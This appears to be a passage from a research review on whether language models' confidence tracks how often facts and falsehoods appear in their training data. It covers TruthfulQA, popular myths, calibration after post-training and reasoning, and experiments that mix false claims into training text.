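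The researchers counted how often each subject and object appeared in the same training sequence, covering about 10,000 names and 2 trillion tokens for the OLMo models. A relation's average co-occurrence correlated with edit success at 0.82, compared with 0.66 for the subject's frequency alone and 0.59 for the object's. Edits worked more than 90% of the time once the pairs in a relation had co-occurred on average about 1,000 times in OLMo 7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and 4,000 times in OLMo 1B. For the OLMo models, it made no difference whether this happened early or late in training.

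A model can know a fact without storing it this way. OLMo 7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, even though a star and its constellation appeared together only 21 times on average and the edits worked 44% of the time. The thresholds apply to averages over whole relations in three models. None of these measurements concerns confidence.

A second experiment in the study tests how closely confidence follows frequency. If the two were closely linked, the probability a model assigns to a correct answer should indicate how common that answer is in the training text. Merullo and colleagues trained a regression to estimate how often the answer occurs, then tested it on a different model and on relations it hadn't seen. When the regression used only the log-probability of the correct answer and the model's accuracy, 42% of its estimates for GPT-J were within a factor of ten of the true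 count, compared with 31% for always guessing the average. For OLMo, both methods scored 41%. Measures of the linear encoding raised the regression's scores to 65% for GPT-J and 49% for OLMo.

When questions differ in kind, a model's confidence in an answer is a poor guide to how often that answer appeared in training. This is expected if confidence depends on the share of relevant texts that give the answer. A model can be nearly certain of both a capital that appears millions of times and a chief executive who appears a few hundred times, as long as the texts agree on each. *Popular but Wrong* calculates its correlations separately for directors and singers, because counts are easier to compare within each group.

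Even within a relation, a model may learn facts with equal counts in different ways, and counting shared documents can't show which way it learned them. Zhang (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, found that models store word co-occurrence in their middle layers and factual associations in lower ones. Knowledge of co-occurrence was enough for simple questions but carried over poorly to reasoning.

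### Where does stated confidence come from?

Counting how often a text occurs doesn't show whether it affected a particular answer. In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) tried to measure that effect for the confidence that models state as a number. For each question, they retrieved ten training texts that resembled the question and answer, and ten that resembled the request for a confidence rating. They estimated each text's influence by comparing gradients. A text scores highly if training on it would change the model in much the same direction as training on the stated rating.

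In OLMo 2 13B, texts about the subject matter influenced stated confidence more than texts that only talked about confidence in just 44% of comparisons. The share was 59% in OLMo 2 7B and 54% in the older OLMo 7B. The largest model's stated confidence thus seems to depend more on how people talk about certainty than on what they wrote about the subject, so it would be a poor way to study the effects of content frequency.

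The estimates are rough because Xia and colleagues retrieved texts by shared words, which would miss relevant passages worded differently. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) also notes that the collection they searched, Dolma v1.7, only approximates OLMo 2's training mixture.

### A newer test with multiple-choice questions

The closest test on newer models had a more negative result. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) wrote several versions of the same multiple-choice questions, changing only the popularity of the wrong options, measured by Wikipedia page views. In one version the wrong options were random. In another, the "popular trap", all three were more popular than the correct answer. They tested 22 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and measured confidence as the probability a model assigned to the letter it chose.

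When the wrong options were picked at random, confidence was almost unrelated to the popularity of the chosen answer. Across the 22 models, the correlations on the largest question set ranged from −0.12 to 0.05. In the popular trap, where the correct answer is always the least popular option, 21 of the 22 correlations were negative, reaching −0.39. Models would show this pattern if they were more confident when they were right.

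Abdallah and colleagues report a strong association between familiarity and certainty, but on one question set in the popular trap, the models were no more confident in very popular choices than in others. Mean confidence was 0.53 for unpopular choices, 0.57 for moderately popular ones and 0.52 for very popular ones, while accuracy was 46%, 57% and 4%. The models were therefore badly overconfident in very popular choices. The low accuracy for these choices is largely built into the test, since the most popular option in the trap is always wrong.

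Although a name's popularity hardly shows in the same models' confidence in multiple-choice answers, it is strongly reflected in the probability they assign to the name on its own. Abdallah and colleagues also measured this log-probability, and it correlated with page views at 0.70 on average. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the correlation rose from 0.51 in the smallest model to 0.85 in the largest.

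The multiple-choice format may explain part of the difference from *Popular but Wrong*. Confidence in "B" is the probability of a letter, while confidence in a freely written answer includes the probability of the name itself. Letters also differ in frequency. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (2024) found that "c)" appears about twice as often as "d)" in the Pile, and warns that such differences could affect multiple-choice tests.

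Abdallah and colleagues also tested commercial models. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 65% with random options to 59% in the popular trap, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 63% to 55%. Popular wrong answers seem to mislead these models. But without token probabilities, the test can't establish how confident the models were in their wrong answers.

### Other explanations for the correlations

All this evidence is correlational, as Ni and colleagues acknowledge for their own study. Wikipedia counts are a reasonable substitute for counts from the training text, given how well page views predict the probability of a name. But Wikipedia counts may miss people who are well known in fan forums, technical texts or languages other than English.

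Popular subjects also differ from obscure ones in ways that could raise confidence by themselves. People write about them at greater length and in more varied wording, and a famous film is more likely to appear in quizzes that resemble the test questions. Averaging confidence over tokens can also inflate the scores of familiar names. Once a model has written "Steven Spiel", the ending "berg" is almost certain, which raises the average even if the model assigned a low probability to naming him. The endings of unfamiliar names are less predictable, so they raise the average less. Controlling for sitelinks removes only the part of these effects that sitelinks measure.

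Another limitation is that nearly all the models with measured confidence have 32 billion parameters or fewer, and GPT-3.5, which produced the strongest correlations, dates from 2023. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that on trivia the link with frequency is stronger in larger models, but a model that makes fewer mistakes on common subjects also has fewer chances to be confidently wrong about them. To find out whether frequency itself raises confidence, researchers would have to change how often a claim appears in a model's training data while keeping everything else about the claim the same.

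## Do models find popular falsehoods more probable than the truth?

Models sometimes find popular falsehoods more probable than the truth, but how often depends on which falsehoods a researcher picks and what text precedes them. Early models gave false answers to most of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test written to elicit popular misconceptions. But a base model trained on the same dataset as some of those early models assigned the higher probability to the true version of a medical claim in 88% of pairs. Current assistants reject most well-known myths when asked about them directly, but their answers don't show how much probability they assign to the myths as text.

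### TruthfulQA and imitative falsehoods

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, call a false answer an *imitative falsehood* if it has a high likelihood under the model's training distribution. For example, a model could say that cracking your knuckles may cause arthritis because it learned that claim from its training text. Larger models learn the training distribution better, so Lin and colleagues expected them to produce more of these falsehoods, a pattern they called inverse scaling. Larger models should still make fewer errors that come from not learning the training text well enough, such as wrong answers to multiplication problems.

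They wrote 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. They began with questions that some people would answer falsely, tested them on the largest GPT-3 model, and dropped those it consistently got right, which left 437. They used this experience to write another 380, which they did not test on the model. They counted an answer as true if it avoided asserting anything false, so "I have no comment" was true but not informative.

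| | True | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 350 million parameters | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |
| GPT-Neo, 125 million | 43.6% | 54.3% | 10.3% |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 26.8% | 90.0% | 18.2% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion, "helpful" prompt | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% |
| Human participant | 94% | not given | 87% |

The larger models were less truthful, as predicted, but they also gave far fewer uninformative answers. Among informative answers, about one in five was true for both the smallest and the largest model in each family. Much of the fall in truthfulness therefore came from larger models giving informative answers more often.

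A multiple-choice version avoids this problem and bears more directly on confidence. Lin and colleagues fed each reference answer to the model after the question and computed the share of probability that went to the true ones:

$$\text{score}(q) = \frac{\sum_{a \in \text{true}} P(a \mid q)}{\sum_{a \in \text{true} \,\cup\, \text{false}} P(a \mid q)}.$$

GPT-J was 12% less truthful on this measure than the 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo, and no model did significantly better than random guessing. So the models' teacher-forced probabilities did not favour true answers on these questions.

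Dropping the questions that GPT-3 answered correctly was bound to lower its score. But on the 380 questions that were not tested on GPT-3 beforehand, the average truth rating still fell from 0.38 for the smallest GPT-3 to 0.26 for the 6.7-billion-parameter model, then rose slightly to 0.28 for the largest. It also fell from 0.38 for GPT-Neo to 0.29 for the larger GPT-J, and neither model was used to choose the questions. Odd phrasing does not explain the failures either. When Lin and colleagues changed one to three words to turn each question into ordinary trivia, larger models did better, and paraphrasing the original questions made little difference.

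The case for imitation is still indirect, because it rests on these comparisons and not on counts of how often the false answers appear in the training text. Some errors don't look like copies of a popular claim. When asked what percentage of the brain people typically use, GPT-J answered about 20 percent, which is false but differs from the familiar myth of 10 percent.

### Later scores, and clues in the answers

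Inverse scaling did not persist in the results Lin and colleagues added for newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, where the largest sizes improved again, though slowly. A straight-line projection for OpenAI's InstructGPT reached only 48% at $10^{20}$ parameters, against 95% for a person. Anthropic's model got worse with size until its developers trained it to behave as if it were always given a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers. Among more recent models, larger base models also tend to do better, although chat models still score well above base models of similar general ability.

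The multiple-choice scores have become hard to interpret because the wording of the answers helps reveal which one is true. In the original format, several wrong options were often paraphrases of one another, so a model could pick the odd one out. Lin and colleagues replaced it in 2025 with a choice between one true and one false answer. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six features of the answers in the new version, such as length, hedging and the number of negations. Without the questions, it separated true answers from false ones with 68.9% accuracy. According to the paper's project page, that was higher than the scores of 16 of the 18 models on one public leaderboard in September 2026.

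Negation is the main clue to which answers are true. By that page's count, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. Namjoo and colleagues point out that "no" is often the right reply to a question about a misconception, so some imbalance is natural. But a model that has learned to contradict the question will look truthful whether or not it knows the fact. Larger classifiers find even more clues. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on the answer options alone reached 83% accuracy. The paper recommends letting models answer freely and having another model compare the reply with a reference.

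The clues do not seem to have changed which models score highest. Namjoo and colleagues removed the pairs in which the clues most gave away the answer, leaving 476 of 790, and the ranking of 14 open models on the remaining pairs correlated at 0.915 with their ranking on the full set. The clues matter more for anyone who uses the test to train a detector of false statements. On new misconception questions where the false answer had the true-looking style, a classifier built on Llama 3.2 3B scored 27% when trained on the full set and 45% when trained on the cleaned set.

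### Newer tests of misconceptions

Models from 2024 and 2025 accept far fewer myths than people do. Koopman and Zuccon (2025), in *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, asked four models whether 50 popular psychology myths were true or false, including the claim that we use only 10% of our brains. Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Llama 4 model each accepted 8% of the myths, Llama 3.3 70B accepted 22%, and GPT-4o accepted 24%. In the results the paper uses for comparison, people accepted between 51% and 63%.

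All 50 claims on the list are supposed to be false, so a model that rejected everything would get a perfect score. The test needs true statements that sound like myths, which such a model would get wrong. Some of the claims are also not clearly false, such as the claim that psychiatric labels stigmatize people and cause harm.

If a model reproduced what most people believe, it would have accepted about half of these myths. But a common belief can be refuted in print more often than it is supported, because textbooks, encyclopedias and fact-checkers write about it. Koopman and Zuccon suggest that the models may have been trained on more text refuting the myths than supporting them, though they could not check this. If so, the low acceptance rates would be an effect of training frequency.

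A larger study, *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025), looked at models' probabilities instead of their final answers. It used 3,202 four-option exam questions, each answered by at least 50 students, and compared the probabilities models gave the wrong options with how often students chose them. The two tended to agree, more so in larger models, and the agreement was clearest when the probabilities were for an option's text instead of its letter. Students and models might agree because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, even if neither had seen the mistake before. The study also compared only the wrong options, so a model could favour the same error as students and still give the right answer a higher probability.

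### Shared false memories in the Pythia models

Sanchez made the most direct comparison between a model's probabilities and the popularity of a false belief. He gave true and false versions of the same claim to seven Pythia models, ranging from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, and took the ratio of the two confidence scores. On 13 shared false memories, such as "Luke, I am your father", the ratio rose with the proportion of people who hold the false memory. The rank correlation was 0.718 for the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.652 for both the 410-million and 6.9-billion-parameter models. Sanchez concludes that teacher-forced confidence follows how readily a belief spreads through text, not whether it is true.

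Thirteen items give only a rough estimate of the correlation. The standard method converts it to $z = \operatorname{artanh}(0.652) \approx 0.78$, which has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{13-3} \approx 0.32$. Converting back gives a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.89, so the correlation is probably positive, but it could be weak or very strong. The results at three sizes add little evidence, because the Pythia models were all trained on the same text and tested on the same items.

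The source of some of the belief figures is unclear. YouGov asked 1,000 American adults about nine topics in August 2022, and the instructions for the *Confidence Cartography* software also mention nine items. With nine items, a correlation of 0.652 would have a p-value of about 0.06, but the reported p-value is 0.016, which fits 13 items. So four of the belief figures must come from another source, or some topics must count more than once.

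In the poll, 62% chose "Luke, I am your father" and 17% chose the real line, "No, I am your father", but the poll measured what people recall rather than what they write. The Pythia models' training text is public, so counting each wording in it would test the explanation better.

The correlation between how many people share a false memory and the model's ratio of false to true confidence can be positive even if the model always gives the true version more confidence. Suppose the ratio is 0.6 for a memory that 13% of people share, 0.8 for one that 40% share and 0.9 for one that 62% share. The rank correlation is perfect, but every ratio is below 1. *Confidence Cartography* also reports that widespread errors like the Darth Vader line get higher confidence than the correct versions, but this is a separate finding, and testing it requires counting how often the false version gets higher confidence.

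The wording of a misquotation can raise its probability for reasons unrelated to belief. The software scores each token given the ones before it, so the first word of a sentence gets no score when nothing precedes it. For the Darth Vader line, the scores would then depend only on how well ", I am your father" follows "Luke" or "No". Many sentences begin with "No, I" and very few with "Luke, I", so "am your father" would be a less likely continuation of "No, I". The misquote could therefore score higher even if both lines were equally common in the training text. "Berenstein" has a similar advantage over "Berenstain" because many surnames end in "-stein".

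The signal also appears so early in training that it is more likely to come from spelling and phrasing than from what the text says about *Star Wars*. Sanchez found that it was stable by step 256, less than 0.2% of the way through training, when a model can have learned little beyond common words and short phrases. The link between the frequency of terms and accuracy on trivia appeared in the larger Pythia models only after 65,000 steps.

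Medical myths are a better test of belief, because two sentences about a treatment can differ in what they claim without either being a famous quotation. The 6.9-billion-parameter model gave the true version higher confidence in 22 of the 25 pairs that *Confidence Cartography* lists (88%, with a 95% interval of roughly 70% to 96%). On a separate test of true and false statements, accuracy rose from 71% for the smallest model to 92% for the largest. As with ordinary trivia, popularity and truth explain these results equally well.

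GPT-J and the Pythia models were trained on the same collection of text, the Pile, yet GPT-J did no better than chance on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions. The way the test items were chosen probably explains much of the difference. Lin and colleagues looked for questions that a model would fail, while Sanchez chose medical claims by hand and does not report testing them on a model first. The format also differed, with Lin and colleagues scoring answers to questions and Sanchez scoring bare statements. Neither Sanchez's 88% nor the TruthfulQA score estimates how often, in general, models find popular falsehoods more probable than the truth.

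### Why an assistant can reject a myth that its base model favours

A base model continues whatever document it seems to be reading. Its probability for a myth is therefore an average over the kinds of document $k$ in which the question $q$ might appear:

$$P(\text{myth} \mid q) = \sum_k P(k \mid q)\, P(\text{myth} \mid q, k).$$

As an invented example, suppose casual web pages answer a question with the myth 90% of the time and reference works do so 10% of the time. If the model gives an 80% probability that the question comes from a casual page and 20% that it comes from a reference work, the myth's probability is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If the prompt raises the probability of a reference work to 90%, the myth's probability falls to 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. The most probable answer changes even though the model's estimates of how often each kind of document repeats the myth stay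 the same.

Changing the prompt can change how often a model answers truthfully, without any training. With an ordinary question-and-answer prompt, the largest GPT-3 gave true answers to 20% of the TruthfulQA questions. This rose to 58% with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness and fell to 12.5% with one that encouraged falsehoods. Most of the gain from the truthfulness prompt came from non-committal answers, but the share of true answers among the informative ones also rose, from 19% to 34%.

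Post-training probably makes a similar shift permanent by teaching the model to write as a careful assistant whenever a user asks something. It can also teach particular corrections, but it doesn't remove the myth from the network. When Koopman and Zuccon had models write a passage defending each myth and then asked about the myth with that passage in the prompt, acceptance rose to 65% for Llama 3.3, 51% for Gemini and 41% for GPT-4o. Llama 4 was the only exception, at 4%. Passages debunking the myths reduced acceptance to zero for every model except GPT-4o, which accepted 8%.

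A model can give "Luke, I am your father" a high probability as a line of text and, without contradicting itself, say when asked that Darth Vader never says it. The probability depends on everything people write, including jokes and corrections, while the answer depends on what the model has learned to reply to a user. To find out whether confidence would expose an assistant's mistakes, a researcher has to measure it on the assistant's own answer, in its usual format.

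### Does post-training change confidence, or only the answer?

Post-training changes how a model represents truth, though much of the representation stays the same. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They took the difference between the average hidden states for true and false statements as a "truthfulness direction", and used it as a probe to classify statements as true or false. On a set of general facts, a probe from the base Llama model was 81% accurate on the tuned model's hidden states, compared with 82% for a probe from the tuned model. The statements were simple and unambiguous, such as which country a city is in, so the result doesn't show that the two versions treat a popular myth alike.

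Confidence did differ between the versions, but Du and colleagues could not find the cause. They examined "entropy neurons", which make the probability distribution sharper or flatter without changing the tokens' ranking. These neurons were largely the same before and after tuning, so they can't explain the difference.

Tuned models also retain some of the preference for common errors. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* found that agreement with students' wrong answers grew with model size in both instruction-tuned and base models. Developers can therefore make a model choose the right option more often while its remaining probability still goes to the mistakes people usually make.

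A tuned model's confidence also depends more on how the user phrases the question than a base model's does. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 on paraphrases of the same questions. The base model was well calibrated on single wordings, and averaging over several hardly improved its calibration. In the chat model, a larger share of the variation in answers came from changes in wording. An assistant might reject a myth in one wording and accept it with equal confidence in another, and repeated samples from a single wording would not reveal the conflict.

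### What step-by-step reasoning does to the probabilities

When a model reasons before it answers, it usually becomes more certain of its choice, and the increase is larger when the choice is wrong. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, gave seven models more than 15,000 exam questions in 57 subjects, first asking for the letter alone and then for reasoning followed by the letter. Accuracy generally rose with reasoning, so some extra confidence was justified. But on the questions where a model chose the same option both ways, and accuracy was therefore the same, the expected calibration error still increased for all seven models. It rose from 0.06 to 0.21 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.07 to 0.09 for GPT-4o.

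This probably happens because the model conditions its final answer on its own reasoning. By the time it writes the answer letter, it has often written several sentences in favour of one option, and the letter's probability measures how well it fits them. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested this in models that answer questions about images. When the reasoning mentioned an answer more often, the model tended to give that answer a higher final probability, even if it was wrong. The researchers also had a model reason and answer repeatedly in one conversation. After a single round, its confidence was close to 100%, with no gain in accuracy.

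This means that a model may abandon a myth if it recalls the correction while reasoning, but it will probably become more certain of the myth if it starts by restating it. Fu and colleagues did not select their questions for popular misconceptions, so how often each happens is still unknown. In subjects that need little reasoning, such as history, they found that reasoning barely changed accuracy or even lowered it, while confidence in wrong answers rose considerably.

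Sampling complete answers doesn't fully solve the problem. Nakkiran and colleagues found that when base models reasoned before answering, the agreement between their samples no longer reliably matched their accuracy. Their theory predicts this, because a model often can't determine which answer a long calculation will produce before working through it.

Stated confidence can still improve. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared six models trained to reason at length with counterparts that were not, using six datasets. The reasoning models' stated confidence was better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons, and it became more accurate as the reasoning went on. They attribute this to exploring alternatives and backtracking. Ordinary models also improved when examples in the prompt led them to do the same. If a model's written reasoning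 includes doubts, the model can take them into account when it states its confidence, but the probability of its final answer may be close to 1 simply because the reasoning has already settled on that answer.

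## What happens to confidence when training frequencies are changed on purpose?

When researchers increase the share of a false claim in a model's training text, the model gives the claim a higher probability. Several experiments have done this while changing little else, so other differences between popular and obscure subjects can't fully explain the link between frequency and confidence. The size of the effect varies a great deal, depending on what the model has already learned and whether the false statements agree with one another.

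### Mixing falsehoods into further training

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, continued training Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on text about 52 well-established facts. They paired each fact with a plausible falsehood, such as that the tiger, not the cheetah, is the fastest animal, or that the square root of 49 is 8. The new text contained only these two versions, written in many forms, including news items, forum posts and encyclopedia entries, and the researchers varied how much of it gave the false version. They then asked the models about the facts and counted how many answers were correct, gave the trained falsehood, or were ambiguous, matching neither.

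| Share of the new text that is false | Answers that give the falsehood |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | over 55%, reaching about 64% in the largest model |

Ambiguous answers made up roughly 25% to 35% of the total throughout. (The paper's abstract gives a figure of over 55% for everything from 50% upwards, but the detailed results support it only for 90% and 100%.)

When half of the new text was false, it favoured neither version. A model that had learned only from this text should give the true and false versions equally often, or about 35% of the time each if 30% of its answers are ambiguous. The models gave the false version 27% to 33% of the time, which leaves 37% to 43% for correct answers. The correct answers' small advantage must come from what the models learned before the experiment. There are also signs of it when all the new text was false. With 30%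 of answers ambiguous and 55% to 64% false, 6% to 15% were still correct, and the models could not have learned these from the new text.

A second measurement shows that this protection is uneven. Churina and colleagues compared the last-layer scores of the first tokens of the correct and false answers in the 36-layer model. When 10% of the text was false, the correct token led by 3 to 4 points on average. At 50% the false token led by about 1.5 points, and at 100% by about 7.3. The average can favour the false token even when correct answers outnumber false ones, if the facts that change do so by a wide margin. Concrete, widely known facts moved further than specialised ones. One would expect the opposite if frequent mention in earlier training made a fact harder to displace. The reason is hard to establish from only 52 facts.

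Churina and colleagues conclude that the falsehoods replaced the facts without making the models more uncertain, because the share of ambiguous answers hardly changed. But an ambiguous answer is one that matches neither version, so that share can stay the same even if a model becomes split between the true and false versions. If the model's probabilities matched the proportions in the new text exactly, the entropy would be 0.33 nats with 10% false text, 0.69 with 50% and 0.33 again with 90%. Adding falsehoods would first lower the model's confidence in the truth and then, past the halfway point, raise its confidence in the falsehood.

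Tian and Rizoiu (2026) recorded the early part of this process in *Misinformation Without Triggers*. They trained models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and trained a control version of each model on the same number of true statements in the same positions. When they spread 999 false statements over all the countries in the test, the probability of the false answer's first token rose from less than 1% to about 13% in two small Qwen2.5 models. This change was not visible in the models' answers, because neither model named a false capital in reply to any of 55 prompts.

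Adding more false statements changed the models' answers too. The training text always included 465 true statements about each capital. When Tian and Rizoiu added 500 false ones, each of the two models gave the false capital a higher probability than the true one in 18 of 33 cases. With 1,000 false statements, both models did so in every case. Earlier training seems to have had less influence here than in the experiment by Churina and colleagues, although 33 cases are too few to be sure.

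### Is it the count or the share that matters?

Earlier training can't interfere when the people are invented. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) made up 50 pairs of people and trained three models of about 3 billion parameters on 40 sentences about each person. The sentences linked one member of a pair to one institution twice, and the other member to it between 2 and 28 times. The pattern was reversed for a second institution. The test question then gave biographies of both people and asked which one fitted a description. The description mentioned one of the institutions, but both biographies listed it, so it didn't help identify the right person.

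Mentioning the institution still affected the choice. The more often training had linked the institution to the wrong person, the more mentioning it raised that person's probability relative to the right one. At the highest dose, mentioning this institution instead of the other one multiplied the wrong person's relative probability, per token, by about 1.75 in Ministral 3, 1.26 in Qwen2.5 and 1.07 in Llama 3.2. The researchers ran the series of doses three times for each model, and the effect tended to grow with the dose in all nine series, but the counts alone don't determine its size. Tong and colleagues retrained only the last four blocks of each network, and they limit their causal claim to this kind of continued training.

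Because the total number of sentences per person stayed fixed, the experiment changed shares and counts together. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026), a study of grammar, separates them better. It changed how often competing grammatical forms occurred in training. The resulting shift in the model's preferences correlated at 0.84 with the change in the ratio between the forms, but at only 0.41 with the change in raw frequency. This is what one would expect from the pretraining loss.

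However, the ratio of supporting to competing evidence doesn't always predict what a model retains. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) preregistered the prediction that the higher this ratio was for a grammatical rule, the better the rule would survive pretraining on web text. The rank correlation was 0.8 in one setting and −0.5 in two others. These figures are very rough because each setting had only three or four families of rules, and the paper leaves open what determines whether a rule survives.

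### When a surname predicts the answer

A model can be confident of an answer that appears nowhere in its training text if the answer fits a common pattern. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*. They generated profiles of 20,000 fictional people, each with six attributes, including birth city, university and employer. They tied the attributes to surnames, much as a name ending in "-kov" suggests a Russian birthplace. With probability $\rho$, a person had the attribute assigned to their surname; otherwise the attribute was random. They then trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on error-free text that described 10,000 of these people in 50 different ways each.

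They then created strangers by changing the middle names of people in the training text, and asked the models where both groups were born. A useful detector should show that a model is confident about the people in its training text and unsure about the strangers.

A rough calculation shows how the surname pattern makes strangers harder to distinguish from known people. Suppose there are 200 possible cities. If surnames don't help predict the city, a model should spread its probability evenly for a stranger, giving an entropy of $\ln 200 \approx 5.3$ nats. If $\rho = 0.9$, it should put about 90% on the city that goes with the surname, and the entropy falls to about 0.85 nats. For a known person, entropy should be close to zero in both cases, so the pattern shrinks the entropy gap that a detector relies on by more than four-fifths.

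Wang and colleagues tested token probabilities, two entropy measures, an attention-based score and a linear probe on the hidden states. Some worked well at $\rho = 0$, but performance fell sharply as $\rho$ rose, and at 0.9 most were of little use. The same happened when they continued training SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model. A model with perfect recall would still have separated the two groups, since even a gap of 0.85 nats is enough if every known person scores zero. The failure therefore requires both imperfect memory and a strong pattern.

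Whether this confidence is a mistake depends on what it is supposed to measure. If strangers follow the same pattern as everyone else, a guess from the surname at $\rho = 0.9$ will be right about nine times in ten, so 90% confidence is well calibrated. Wang and colleagues count any answer about a stranger as a hallucination, because the model has no record of that person. Their experiment shows that confidence doesn't reliably distinguish a remembered answer from a good guess. For people who don't fit the pattern, the model would be just as confident in a wrong answer.

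Teaching the models to refuse didn't solve the problem. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned them to reply "I don't know" to questions about some strangers, then tested them on 5,000 known people and 5,000 new strangers with similar names. As $\rho$ increased, the models refused fewer questions about strangers and correctly answered fewer about known people. Models with a billion parameters did no better than models with 100 million. Almost all the lost accuracy on known people came from unnecessary refusals rather than wrong answers, so the models were treating known people as strangers as well as strangers as known people.

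### The theoretical argument

Wang and colleagues prove a similar result for kernel regression, a much simpler method that predicts a new point's label from the labels of similar training points. In their setup, each point on a sphere has the label +1 or −1. In one region 99% of the labels are +1, in another 99% are −1, and everywhere else the two are equally likely. They measure confidence as the absolute value of the prediction, $|f(x)|$.

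When a learner fits every training point exactly and still predicts new points well, its confidence on a new point in either patterned region approaches the average label there as the training set grows. That average has size $0.99 - 0.01 = 0.98$. In the unpatterned region, the learner's confidence approaches zero. A detector with any fixed threshold below 0.98 will therefore accept new points in the patterned regions as if the learner had already seen them. A learner that memorised the training points and learned nothing from them about neighbouring points would avoid this, but it couldn't generalise at all.

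The theorem doesn't rule out a threshold between 0.98 and 1, which would still pick out memorised points in this idealised case because their confidence is exactly 1. But language models seldom recall facts with such precision. The link to neural networks also depends on an approximation that holds for extremely wide layers, so the theorem is better read as an explanation of how detection could fail than as a proof that it must fail in GPT-5.

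### The same pattern on SimpleQA

To test larger models, Wang and colleagues used SimpleQA, a collection of short factual questions. They asked GPT-5, DeepSeek V3, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B each question ten times and took the most frequent answer. To measure how strongly the answer is associated with the question, they divided the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both by the number that mention either. They then sorted the questions into five groups by this ratio.

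Stated confidence and agreement among the samples both rose with the overlap. These averages mix right and wrong answers, so the error-detection results are more informative. In both GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, every detection method tested became less accurate as the overlap increased, and most were barely better than guessing in the group with the most overlap.

When asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020, a model named the Association for Computing Machinery instead of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. Overlap may explain the error: on Wikipedia, the phrase "computer scientist" has an overlap of 0.0785 with the association and only 0.0099 with the academy. But this part of the study didn't change any training text, so its evidence is correlational, like the results on films and songs in *Popular but Wrong*. Questions with a high overlap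 may be harder for detectors for another reason, such as having more plausible wrong answers.

### Right and wrong answers at equal frequency

If frequency were all that mattered, a model that saw right and wrong answers equally often would have no preference between them. Krestnikov tested this by training models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with an error. In one version of the training text the errors were random, and in another they followed a consistent false rule, such as $a(b+c) = ab + c$.

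The usual way to measure a model's preference is to check whether it gives the correct answer a higher probability than one wrong answer. This is misleading when the errors are random. Suppose a problem has 12 possible wrong answers and the model hasn't memorized which of them appeared in its training data. If it reproduces the training frequencies, it gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each wrong answer $0.5/12 \approx 0.04$. The correct answer is then 12 times as probable as any single wrong answer, even though the wrong answers together are as probable as the correct one.

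Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of all the wrong answers that the error generator could produce:

$$S = \frac{c}{c + w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_n}.$$

Here $S$ is the correct answer's share, $c$ is the probability the model gives to the correct answer, and $w_1$ to $w_n$ are the probabilities it gives to the $n$ possible wrong ones.

A model that only matches frequencies scores 50% on this measure, however many wrong answers there are.

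| Parameters | Random errors: share against all possible errors | Random errors: share against the one error in the text | Random errors: pairs won by the correct answer | Consistent false rule: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 65.5% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 76.0% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 80.3% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 77.6% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

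At 86 million parameters, the correct answers had a 9-point advantage over an even split. On the two pairwise measures, the advantage was about 28 and 37 points. The smaller models' low scores don't mean that they gave errors more probability than correct answers, because small models also assign some probability to answers that never appeared in their training text. On a related set of problems, even a 3.5-million-parameter model trained without any errors scored only 64%.

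The correct answers had no advantage over the consistent false rules. The shares just under 50% arose because the false solutions were slightly shorter, and shorter texts tend to have higher probabilities. Results were similar in models with 418 million to 3 billion parameters, where correct answers got 54% to 57% against random errors and about 50% against a consistent rule. Krestnikov can't explain one exception, in which the correct answers got 55.6% against a false rule that altered only the first multiplication in a problem and left the remaining steps correct.

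An earlier version of the paper interpreted the preference for correct answers as a preference for whatever is easiest to compress. Krestnikov has since withdrawn the claim that the preference grows with the complexity of the false system, and keeps compression only as a motivation for the work, though it is still in the title. The main evidence was an experiment in which the correct answer won 47% of pairs against a single false rule, but 79% when each problem used one of two false rules at random. The two-rule system takes more information to describe, so the increase seemed to support the compression interpretation. But it came entirely from splitting the errors' probability between two wrong answers. When Krestnikov summed over all the wrong answers, the correct answer's share was 47.9% with one rule and 47.8% with two.

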